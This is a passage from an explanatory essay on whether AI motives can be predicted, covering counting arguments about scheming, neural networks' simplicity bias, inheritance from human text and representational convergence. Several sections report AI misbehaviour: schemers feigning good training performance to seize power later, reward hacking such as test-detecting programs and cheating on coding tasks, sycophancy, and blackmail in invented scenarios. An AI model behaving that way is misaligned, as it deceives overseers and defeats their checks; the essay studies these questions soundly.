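Someone who knows nothing about this process might use the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities one has no reason to tell apart should get equal probability. But the same possibilities can be described in several ways, and the rule gives a different answer for each. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand gave an example in 1889. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle, a straight line joining two points on it, is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

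- Choose the two ends of the chord at random, and turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first end. The chord is longer than a side if its second end falls between the other two corners, on a third of the circle. The answer is 1/3.
- Choose a random point along a radius, and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point is in the half of the radius nearer the centre. The answer is 1/2.
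- Choose a random point inside the circle, and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies in a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The answer is 1/4.

Each method treats some set of possibilities as equally likely, and the wording of the question doesn't determine which set to use. Once we know how someone draws the chords, the paradox disappears.

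The probability that a mind behaves a certain way also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Imagine a toy AI with ten on-off switches, which give it 1,024 settings. A thousand of the settings make it polite, eight make it rude, eight make it silent and eight make it sing. If every setting is equally likely, the probability that it is polite is about 98 per cent. If every kind of behaviour is equally likely, that probability is only 25 per cent. And if we divide the possibilities into "it sings" and "it doesn't" and treat the two as equally likely, the probability that it sings is 50 per cent.

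Belrose and Pope (*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, 2024) conclude that the principle is invalid in general. They write that it seems to work for dice only because people make dice to land on each side equally often. If we applied it to all the angles at which a die could come to rest, we would expect dice to balance on a corner, which they almost never do. Belrose and Pope also discuss the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to apply the principle only to the facts that explain the others. In the toy AI, the switches explain the behaviour, so Huemer would presumably treat the settings as equally likely.

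The principle of indifference is hard to abandon entirely. If one of a thousand people in a town is a murderer and you know nothing else about them, it would be odd to be 90 per cent sure that the baker did it. But when we know how one of the possibilities is selected, we should use that knowledge instead. For example, developers know the distribution from which a computer draws a neural network's starting weights, because they choose it.

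### Cat island

In *Generative AI Space and the Mental Imagery of Alien Minds*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram explores a space of possibilities using an AI that generates pictures from descriptions such as "a cat in a party hat". Inside the network, each picture corresponds to a list of 2,304 numbers, so we can think of it as a point in a space with 2,304 dimensions. Around the point for the cat, he found an "island" of recognisable cats. Further out, the pictures became stranger and then turned into patterns with no obvious connection to cats. He calls the regions between the islands "interconcept space", because people have no words for most of what is there.

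Wolfram says that each island of human concepts takes up perhaps 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ of the volume of the space, or about 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. An island can still be wide with so small a share of the volume, because the space has 2,304 dimensions. If we treat both the island and the whole space as balls, the ratio of their volumes is the ratio of their radii raised to the power 2,304. A volume ratio of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ then means that the island's radius is about 55 per cent of the radius of the whole space. Wolfram's figure is a rough estimate, and he judged by eye whether the pictures still looked like cats.

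People use the islands far more than their volume would suggest, because they type in a description of something they want to see and the system steers toward it. Even the random points that Wolfram tried often gave pictures that looked like people, landscapes or groups of figures, because the network had learned from billions of images people had put on the web. Predictions based only on the volumes would therefore be badly wrong about what the system produces.

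Wolfram then made the network more "alien" by changing its weights. The network had 391 modules, and he set the weights to zero in one module at a time. Sometimes only the cat's expression changed, and sometimes the picture dissolved into noise. As he disabled more modules, the cat eventually vanished. This gives some idea of how minds near a familiar one might differ from it. But he was studying pictures from one network and damaged versions of it, so we can't infer from the volumes how probability is spread over possible minds.

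### The dispute over counting arguments

A counting argument is an inference from "there are more possibilities of kind A than of kind B" to "A is more likely". The best-known dispute about such arguments in AI concerns scheming. Carlsmith uses "schemer" to mean an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He sets out the "strict counting argument" roughly as follows.

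1. An AI that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to get a high reward in training.
2. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or making staples, because any such goal could give it a reason to perform well for now.
3. So more of the possible AIs that get a high reward are schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

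Carlsmith doesn't rely on this version of the argument. He notes that the space of possible goals seems infinite, so the argument needs a measure, not just a count. The fourth step also assumes that training is equally likely to select any of the individual AIs. He compares this with guessing where Bob had dinner. There may be ten Chinese restaurants in town for every Mexican one, but Bob may prefer Mexican food. If we don't know what he likes, it is unclear how much the number of restaurants should affect our guess.

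He gives more weight to a "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be many ways for an AI to end up as a schemer, so without some reason to think that training won't select one, we should take the possibility seriously. He admits the argument is unprincipled, but he still finds it persuasive. For AIs that have goals and understand their own situation, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent.

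He also shows how quickly training could find a goal that doesn't lead to scheming, even if such goals were very rare. In his invented example, 2¹⁰⁰ goals lead to scheming for every one that doesn't. If each step of gradient descent ruled out half of the remaining goals, 100 steps would be enough to find the rare one, and a large training run has many more steps than that. However, this only helps if training works against scheming.

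Belrose and Pope parody this argument by applying it to overfitting, where a network does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. There are far more ways to get new examples wrong than right, so by the same reasoning, trained networks should almost always overfit. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. With 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, more than 10^430,000,000 functions give the right answer to every training example. A function drawn at random from these would get only about 5,000 of the remaining problems right, but networks trained on this task do learn to solve new problems.

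Networks can represent functions that fit the training examples but do badly on others. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do this, and found many such networks close to the good ones. Belrose and Pope conclude that training is nothing like drawing at random from the functions that fit the data, and that there is almost no reason to expect scheming, whose probability they put at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

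In comments on the essay, several readers objected that the parody counts the wrong things. Steven Byrnes wrote that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". Suppose we fill a tape of 1,000 bits at random, and a machine runs the program at the start. A given 10-bit program leaves the other 990 bits free, so it appears at the start of one in 1,024 of all possible tapes. A given 30-bit program appears at the start of fewer than one in a billion. Counting tapes therefore favours simple programs, even though complicated programs are more numerous, and such a count needn't predict overfitting. Scherlis and Belrose's later measurements are consistent with this. An image classifier deliberately trained to do badly on new images occupied a smaller region of the space of weights than a normal one.

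Byrnes thinks that a count of this kind still gives some reason to worry, because a program that reads its goal from whatever random bits come next is shorter than one that specifies a particular goal, such as helpfulness. This assumes that an AI has something like a slot for its goal, separate from the rest of its thinking. Belrose and Pope reject that assumption. They argue that a flexible slot would be inefficient, because the system would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal, and that training tends instead to produce many habits suited to particular situations. If they are right about this, there may be no list of goals to count.

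Another commenter wondered what the counting adds once we weigh the possibilities by simplicity. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that it lands heads about 60 per cent of the time, even though nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, because the tosses have made values far from that very unlikely. Oliver's raffle ticket will probably lose only because the organisers gave every ticket the same chance.

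In his reply, Carlsmith grants that his reasoning would once have given substantial weight to overfitting, but he doesn't think this was a mistake, since people had not yet seen how training behaves. If Bob goes golfing in a town with many more cinemas than golf courses, we learn that he likes golf, but not much about where he will have dinner. Similarly, to argue that scheming is unlikely because networks generalise well, one would have to show that whatever makes them generalise also works against schemers. Carlsmith adds that counting arguments matter much less if there is good evidence about what training favours.

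In a more recent essay, Gyges compares these arguments with a creationist one. Creationists calculate that working proteins are too rare among possible proteins for chance ever to have found one. But evolution makes small changes to proteins that already work. The proteins people use to see red and green are about 96 per cent alike, so evolution can get from one to the other fairly easily, though assembling either by chance would be almost impossible. Gyges thinks AI developers likewise move in small steps from systems they can study.

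Gyges also reads Yudkowsky's trillion-bit count as a counting argument, but concedes that the essay containing it doesn't explicitly say that anyone will draw a mind at random. Gyges's main evidence is a later text in which Yudkowsky warns about a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function", meaning random goals. But that warning is conditional, so it could be true even if nobody ever builds such a system. Gyges accepts that developers could go badly wrong if they misjudged how big a step they were taking or how well they understood their existing systems.

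### Unintended, dangerous or unpredictable

The dispute is about whether AI will be dangerous, not whether we can know what it will do. If the strict counting argument were sound, we would be extremely uncertain about AIs' goals but much less uncertain about their behaviour, because schemers with 2¹⁰⁰ different goals would all perform well in training and seek power later.

An AI can also have a goal that nobody intended and still be easy to predict. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay describes a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Anyone who knew this could have predicted what it would do when the coin was somewhere else. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games fixed the problem.

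An unintended goal doesn't have to be catastrophic, either. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that, on the usual definitions, an AI counts as misaligned if its goals are merely unintended or undesirable. Concluding that it would take power away from humanity requires a stronger assumption, for example that it cares far too little about the harm of doing so, or that it values some other goal so highly that success would outweigh the harm.

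But scheming would make it much harder to predict whether an AI is honest. A schemer and an honest AI might behave identically throughout training, so even after a perfect record of good behaviour, we might not know which we had. The entropy of this yes-or-no question is about 0.8 bits at Carlsmith's estimate of 25 per cent and about 0.01 bits at Belrose and Pope's 0.1 per cent, though the two estimates are not about exactly the same systems. Both figures are tiny beside a trillion bits, but entropy doesn't measure importance, and this may be the question about an AI that people most need to answer.

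## How training narrows the range of minds

Training narrows the range of likely AI systems in two ways. Neural networks compute simple functions far more often than they would if all functions were equally likely, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Systems trained on human writing also inherit some traits of the people who wrote it. A narrower range makes an AI more predictable, but a predictable AI may still be unlike a human, and it may be unsafe whether or not it resembles one.

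### From weights to functions

Each setting of a network's weights, or parameters, determines a function, which we can think of as a complete table of inputs and answers. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied how settings match up with functions. Many settings give the same function, and some functions come from far more settings than others.

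Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and a single answer of 0 or 1. There are 2⁷, or 128, possible combinations of inputs, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, such lists. The network could compute almost all of them. The researchers set its weights at random up to ten billion times and recorded which function it computed each time. Some functions came up again and again, although the chance of seeing any function twice would have been less than one in a billion billion if all had been equally likely.

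The *r*th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7 × *r*). The most common function therefore comes up about 1.1 per cent of the time, compared with a probability of 3 × 10⁻³⁹ if all functions were equally likely. If the formula holds for the whole list, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but this is an extrapolation, because ten billion samples are too few to show how rare the rarest functions are. The formula also implies that about 10¹⁹ functions are needed to account for half of the total probability, so the function of a network with random weights is still hard to guess.

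The common functions were all simple, in the sense that a computer could compress their lists of answers. One can see why from the function that always answers 0. The network computes it whenever the total reaching its last unit stays below a threshold, and a great many settings of the other weights allow this. A list that looks like 128 coin tosses requires a much more exact adjustment. Valle Pérez and colleagues also cite a mathematical limit on the probability of a function *f*,

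P(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*),

where *K*(*f*) is an estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity and *a* and *b* are constants. If *a* is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit, as in the length-weighted prior. The limit doesn't prove that networks favour simple functions, but it does mean that any function they strongly favour must be simple.

### Whether training follows the same odds

Random weights almost never give a useful network, so these odds matter only if gradient descent roughly follows them. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained a million networks, each starting from different random weights, to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Each network learned from the same 10,000 images and then labelled the same 100 new ones, which can be labelled odd or even in about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways. They counted how often each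 labelling appeared, then estimated how often it would appear if they instead kept drawing random weights and threw away every network that made a mistake on the 10,000 images.

The two sets of odds agreed closely. In both, the same few tens of labellings made up 90 per cent of the probability. This is partly because the networks got about two images in a hundred wrong, and only 5,051 labellings contain two mistakes or fewer. But the networks also tended to get the same images wrong. Someone who had seen the earlier runs could therefore have written a short list of labellings that would probably have included the next network's answers to all 100 images.

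Later work makes the agreement look less general. Scherlis and Belrose think it is probably false that the training of real networks follows these odds exactly. They expect a looser match, in which a network's design makes simple functions abundant and gradient descent finds those that fit the examples without favoring some over others. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, calculate that late in training, networks follow a modified version of the odds that also depends on which settings training can easily reach. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the agreement depends on the amount of data. When examples are scarce, the random networks that fit them vary widely on new examples, and gradient descent finds unusually good ones. With more examples, the typical random network that fits them does almost as well as a trained one. So in some conditions the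 training procedure narrows the range further than the network's design does.

### A built-in Occam's razor

As with programs, each added bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions, so complicated functions could still be more likely overall even if each one were unlikely. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found that in a standard network each added bit also roughly halves a function's probability. This simplicity bias almost cancels the growth in the number of functions, so a network with random weights is about equally likely to compute a function of any level of complexity. The training examples then determine which level it ends up with.

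Mingard and colleagues tested this with functions of seven binary inputs, training networks on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations and testing them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions give the right answers on the first 64, and choosing among these at random would do no better than chance on the others. The standard network did much better than chance when the function it had to learn was simple. The researchers weakened the simplicity bias by starting training from much larger random weights. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but there were so many more complicated functions that the network usually learned something more complicated than the right one, and made many more mistakes.

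Mingard and colleagues could also forecast the results of training. A function that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs has about a 0.1 per cent chance of getting 64 random examples right, since 0.9⁶⁴ is about 0.001. They combined such chances with the odds that a network with random weights would have each level of complexity. The resulting forecast closely matched the complexity of the functions that networks learned in a thousand training runs. It needs only the network's design and the task, so someone could make it before the network existed, though it doesn't predict a particular network's answers.

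The bias toward simplicity comes from parts that engineers chose. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) examined untrained networks with random weights. Many modern networks use units called ReLUs, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Networks built from ReLUs computed simple functions regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. With some other units, the functions became much more complicated as the networks got deeper. Connections that let a signal skip a layer made the functions simpler, while multiplying signals together, as language models do, made them more complicated. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias toward smooth functions over jagged ones. Its functions looked like television static, and training it was practically useless.

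So a randomly chosen *design* might have no simplicity bias. Teney and colleagues suggest that the popular parts became popular because they suit real-world data, in which simple patterns are common. They also generated text from untrained copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and found it simpler than random text. But developers may sometimes have reason to weaken the bias. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, found that the bias was close to ideal for classifying images but that networks biased toward greater complexity did better on several other tasks.

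Most of these experiments used small networks and questions with two possible answers. Mingard and colleagues wrote in 2025 that much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases, which arise during training. Nobody has measured how strongly probability concentrates for a large language model, as they did for networks with seven inputs.

### Simple but unfamiliar

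A simple function may be one that no person would think of using. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on examples with several features, each enough on its own to give the right answer. The networks relied only on the simplest feature, even when there were 249 complex ones. They did no better than chance when the researchers scrambled the simple feature, but scrambling the other 249 made no difference. In another test, each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. A person would have noticed both, but the networks used only the digit.

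Features like these are called shortcuts when they work in training but fail elsewhere. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) found that a larger share of possible weight settings rely on simple cues, and that networks are more likely to adopt those cues. In photographs of faces, networks tended to rely on ethnicity rather than age when both fitted the labels equally well. Someone who knew this could have predicted which feature the networks would use, but being able to predict it would not have made the networks fair to use.

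More data can lead a network to stop relying on a shortcut. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning to compressing the training examples into two parts, a rule and a list of corrections. Suppose one rule takes 100 bits to write down and is wrong 5 per cent of the time, while another takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the first rule takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the short rule and its corrections take up less space than the long rule until there are about 3,100 examples. They found that as the amount of data grew, neural networks changed which features they used in the order this theory predicts. But they warn that more data can also lead a network to use complicated, unreliable cues.

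Transformers, the design behind most language models, also have a strong simplicity bias. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a study in which researchers constructed noisy datasets that transformers fail to learn from because their bias toward simple functions is so strong.

### What human writing passes on

Training on human writing gives more reason to expect an AI to resemble us. When a language model learns to predict text, it receives a penalty of log₂(1/*p*) bits for each word, where *p* is the probability it gave that word. Suppose a story reads, "Maya hid Tom's birthday present in the shed. When he asked what was in there, she said", and the next word is "nothing". A model that has learned only which words tend to follow "said" might give "nothing" a probability of one in a thousand, for a penalty of about ten bits. A model that somehow represents that Maya wants to surprise Tom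 might give it a probability of one half, for a penalty of one bit.

Human writing is full of sentences that depend on what people want, believe or find embarrassing. Changes to the weights that help a language model keep track of these things will usually lower the penalty for wrong predictions. Training therefore tends to make the model represent human concepts, even though nobody programs them in.

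But, as with the schoolchild and the calculator, a good predictor doesn't have to resemble what it predicts. With unlimited computing power, a program could in principle predict human writing by simulating whole worlds with people in them, which is not how people understand one another. Language models have far less computing power, so they presumably need concepts that take less computation, but these might not be human ones. They also learn to continue the words of saints, swindlers and murderers in novels, so they learn a range of human characters, some of whom would be dangerous if they had any power.

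In the reinforcement learning that usually follows, developers reward answers based on results or people's ratings, so the answers no longer have to resemble anything a person wrote. This can strengthen one of the inherited characters, such as a polite and patient assistant, but it can also add habits that nobody wanted. For example, if developers reward a system whenever its program passes a set of tests, a program that detects the tests and prints the expected answers gets the same reward as one that solves the problem.

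*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) discusses two examples of bad behaviour that such rewards seem to have caused. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, as some students cheat on schoolwork, and OpenAI's ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update, as some courtiers are towards rulers.

Reinforcement learning can also weaken human habits. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model it had trained by rewarding correct answers, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The model became much better at mathematics, but its written reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For a later model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. Mixing languages is a mild change, and bilingual people do it too, but it shows that rewarding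 only results can make a system's reasoning harder for people to follow. Nobody knows how far this would go with much more training of the same kind.

### Three routes to an AI's motives

Bostrom discussed inheritance long before there were large language models. In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), he argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He didn't conclude that a superintelligence's motives would be unknowable, and gave three ways to predict something about them:

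- **Design.** If the designers can reliably give the system a goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal.
- **Inheritance.** If they make it by copying a human brain in detail, it may keep the motives of the person they copied, though the copying or later improvements could corrupt these.
- **Convergent instrumental reasons.** Some things, such as resources, are useful for a wide range of goals, so we can predict that many agents would seek them even if we don't know what they ultimately want.

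Current systems fit the first two only loosely. Developers choose the data and rewards but can't write a goal directly into the weights, and a language model inherits its traits from what people wrote, not from anyone's brain. Even if these methods worked perfectly, they would make an AI easier to predict, but not necessarily safe. A dictator's AI might do exactly what its designers intended and still be dangerous, and a perfect copy of a cruel person would also be cruel.

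### A thin surface in a large space

In 2023 Quintin Pope, who later wrote the counting arguments essay with Belrose, argued more broadly that the minds people might actually build vary much less than mind design space as a whole. He was replying to an interview in which Yudkowsky described his map again, this time as a sphere, and compared humans to cars of the same make and model, painted slightly different colours.

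Pope objected that real things in a space with many dimensions usually lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions. A mountain road, for example, winds through three-dimensional space, but a driver can give her position on it with one number, the distance from the start. We can infer little from the size of the mountains about how far apart two cars on the road can be.

Pope argues that few learning methods produce powerful minds in real conditions. Brains and current AI systems both learn mainly by predicting what comes next, with a smaller amount of learning from reward, although most AI researchers weren't trying to copy the brain. The choice of training data is also limited, and most of the data is human text, much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Pope thinks the data matter more than the details of the learning method, because the method is much simpler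 than the data. He therefore expects AIs to be closer to humans than Yudkowsky's picture suggests.

Pope argued that training has little room to vary, citing an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million weights by adjusting only 40 numbers. But the researchers chose what those 40 numbers would control by first training the network in the ordinary way. The experiment shows that one kind of training run can follow a narrow path, but a different task might need a different 40 numbers.

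One reader replied that Pope's picture was compatible with Yudkowsky's. Suppose that minds can vary in 40 ways and that humans differ from one another in only three of them. If each of the 40 has two settings, there are about a trillion possible kinds of mind, and only eight are human. A trillion is very small compared with the space of all programs, but it leaves plenty of room for minds unlike ours.

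Pope answered that human data can bring an AI close to us in the ways that matter for values and behaviour, even if its design differs from a brain's. He admitted that huge gaps remained between what a language model learns from and what shapes a person. Neither side had measured how many ways minds can vary or which of those ways the data determine, so the numbers in the reply are only illustrative.

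Both views weaken the case for unknowability. If 40 settings were enough to describe any mind that people could build, even an AI that differed from us in 37 of them would have a very short description. Researchers would still have to find out what the settings were and how each affected behaviour, but there would be a limited number to study, and the AI wouldn't need to resemble the researchers for them to study it.

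Similar knowledge also doesn't imply similar goals. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that two agents could have exactly the same picture of the world but different rewards, and end up killing each other.

### "Practically impossible to predict"

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make one of the strongest claims against predicting an AI's motives in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training may not reward what developers think they are asking for, that the system may come to prefer something different from either, and that it may satisfy its preferences in unexpected ways once it has more power. They say a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict" and almost certainly won't match ours, however developers train it. They compare training to evolution. Nobody who knew only that natural selection favours reproduction would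 have predicted that humans would love ice cream or that peacocks would grow enormous tails.

Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident about outcomes than about preferences. They expect that a powerful enough AI with almost any of these preferences would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, reply that the comparison with evolution is poor. Natural selection can change only an organism's genes, which contain none of what it learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network directly, so it is more like learning in a brain. They give the example of a child who grows up in a culture where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral. We can predict quite reliably that the child will come to think so too.

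Pope had made the related point that people learn to crave ice cream because eating it sets off a reward in the brain. By the same reasoning, he argued, an AI should be less likely to acquire a bad habit if its developers never reward the habit. He conceded that avoiding such rewards isn't easy, since developers often use a second AI system to give the rewards and don't know exactly what it will reward.

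The example of the child works best when training distinguishes the intended preference from the alternatives. In the video game where an AI learned to go right instead of collecting the coin, both habits earned the same reward in training, so nobody could have told from the reward alone which one the AI would learn. Our prediction about the child also relies on what we have seen of other children, and we may have no such experience with a new kind of AI.

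Barnett and colleagues also examine Yudkowsky and Soares's evidence for "alien drives", which includes AI models that blackmailed people or chose to let someone die in invented scenarios, and xAI's chatbot Grok praising Hitler. Barnett and colleagues point out that all of this is recognisably human behaviour, and conclude that it supports "human drives" instead. Their point about likeness is reasonable, but it's hardly reassuring about safety. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that AI systems became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as developers found and fixed problems.

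Barnett and colleagues mainly object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory can't be tested. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. However, we trust the coworker partly because we know what people are usually like, and the two sides disagree about whether we can make similar assumptions about an AI.

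Some readers of the essay thought logical arguments about future systems should count even without experiments, because some dangers might not appear until AIs are much more capable. Another reader thought the question of alien preferences was a distraction, because humans want many different things and a single human who became superintelligent could also be a disaster for everyone else.

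## Whether separately trained systems turn out alike

Training narrows the range of possible minds, but different kinds of training might narrow it to different parts of that range. If systems from different companies turn out alike, studying one also teaches researchers about the others. If not, researchers have to start again with each new system. They have looked for similarities in networks' internal activity and in their answers.

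### Comparing networks from the inside

A network's representation of an input is the pattern of activity that the input produces in the network's units, which researchers record as a list of numbers. Researchers can compare two networks by checking which inputs each one represents as similar. Comparing the lists number by number makes no sense, because the units come in no particular order and one network may have more of them. Similarly, two maps of a city may use different grids and scales, but both should show the station nearer to the post office than to the airport.

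Suppose one network takes pictures and the other takes text. A common measure, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, compares them as follows.

1. Collect pictures with captions, say 1,024 of them. Give the pictures to the first network and the captions to the second.
2. For each picture, list the *k* other pictures whose representations are closest to it. Do the same for its caption.
3. Count how many items appear on both lists, and divide by *k*.
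4. Average the result over all the pictures.

Two networks that agree about every neighbour score 1. If *k* is 10, two unrelated networks score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses the similarities between all pairs of inputs, near and far. Its maximum is also 1, but it is stricter in one respect, because two networks can have the same neighbours for each input and still get a low CKA score if they differ in how close those neighbours are.

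### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks with different training goals, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the networks work back from them toward the same world.

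Their first test used 78 vision networks. The networks that did well on many visual tasks represented photographs in similar ways, while the weak ones differed more from one another. They then compared vision networks with language models and found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision networks. But the two networks shared at most 1.6 of ten neighbours on average, where chance would give 0.1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between this and full overlap was noise or a real difference.

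"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why separately trained networks might converge on similar representations. The more tasks a network must do, the fewer representations work well for all of them. Larger networks can also get closer to the best representation, and networks tend to favor simpler representations over more complicated ones that work equally well.

They also proved a result for an idealised world, in which some networks learn to tell whether two observations *a* and *b* occurred close together. The best representation for this task makes the similarity of *a* and *b* equal, apart from a constant, to

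log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))].

If thunder and lightning each occur in one moment out of 100, they would coincide by chance in one out of 10,000. If they actually coincide in one out of 200, the ratio in the brackets is 50. If every event also produces exactly one picture and one sentence, the ratio is the same for pictures and sentences, so a vision network and a language model would arrive at the same similarities.

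In the real world, one picture can have many captions, and a picture and its caption may carry different information. Language may be unable to describe what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to draw a belief in free speech. For colour, however, text and images give similar results. Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that language models place colours at distances much like those people perceive, and they got roughly the same arrangement by counting which colours occur together in photographs.

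They also note that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make systems alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Their argument covers only systems that do well at many tasks, so a program that only predicts protein shapes might have little in common with one that only keeps a car in its lane.

### Translation without a dictionary

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested a stronger claim about networks that turn text into lists of numbers called embeddings. They took embeddings of a million passages from one network and of a million different passages from another, then trained a translator to convert the first kind into the second without any matching pairs. They trained it to produce embeddings that a program built to detect fakes could not tell from real ones, that returned to the originals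 when translated back, and that preserved how similar the passages were to one another.

For two networks called GTE and GTR, the translated embedding was closest to the correct one, out of 8,192 candidates, in 91 per cent of cases. Without translation, this almost never happened. But three of the networks, including GTE, were built on the same earlier language model, BERT. Those three networks' embeddings were so alike that the correct match was nearly always the closest even without translation.

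Translation worked less well on unfamiliar material. When the networks were built on different earlier models, the translator found the right match for 1 to 60 per cent of medical records, depending on the pair. With CLIP, a network trained partly on pictures, success ranged from almost zero to 72 per cent. Training the translator was also unreliable, so Jha and colleagues made several attempts for each pair and kept the best.

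Davidson's interpreter could see the ketch his companion was talking about, while this translator had only the pattern of similarities among passages it never saw. Where it succeeds, the two networks' schemes are clearly translatable. But both networks had learned from human writing, so the result doesn't show whether a translator would succeed with a mind that hadn't.

### Neighbours and distances

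Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later showed, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that the measures can make large networks look alike for reasons unrelated to what they learned. CKA gives a positive score even to unrelated lists of random numbers, and the score rises as the lists get longer. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 chances of a lucky match, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

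To correct for chance, Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison many times with the pictures and captions shuffled so that they no longer matched. They counted only the part of the real score that was higher than nearly all the shuffled scores. With this correction, across 204 pairs of vision and language networks, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which things are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

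In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) questioned even the agreement about neighbours. In a set of 1,024 pictures, two networks may agree only because the set contains no closer match. In a much larger set, a vision network might match a photograph of a car with a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set to 15 million, the overlap between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap between two vision networks, or between two language models, stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets.

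The overlap between vision and language held steady when the number of neighbours was kept at 1 per cent of the set. The two kinds of network therefore agree about broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions improved the agreement, but only up to between 100 and 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer became more like vision networks as they improved on tests of reasoning and knowledge. On two older tests of language, the trend towards greater similarity partly continued.

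*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared the networks' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the shortest total length that connects every item, like the shortest road network joining all the towns in a country. More capable networks shared more links, even after correcting for chance, but the lengths of the links matched much less closely. The paper concluded that networks converge on large-scale structure as well as on which items are neighbours.

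Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies reach different conclusions partly because their tests differ in strictness. About 88 per cent of the links the trees shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little evidence about large-scale structure. The drop in the larger set comes at least partly from a finer test. The correction for luck can also mislead, because the luckiest layer in a large network may have an especially high chance score. In one family of language models, the correction turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85, but it did not reverse the trend when Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers. They conclude that whether the whole arrangement converges is still an open question.

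They also proved that more data does not always remove the differences. In a simple network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, two training runs can reach equally good solutions with different distances, however many examples they use. Weight decay, a common technique that keeps the weights small, removes this difference. When two networks are trained toward different goals, their distances can also have the same order from smallest to largest but different values. These proofs cover only simplified networks, and several of the predictions failed in ordinary networks.

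Some philosophical critics accept much of the likeness but object to calling it a convergence of representations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a statistical model of reality isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the likeness may be spurious correlation. Shuffling the captions can rule out chance, but not a systematic cause such as the habits of the people who write captions.

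### The same mistakes

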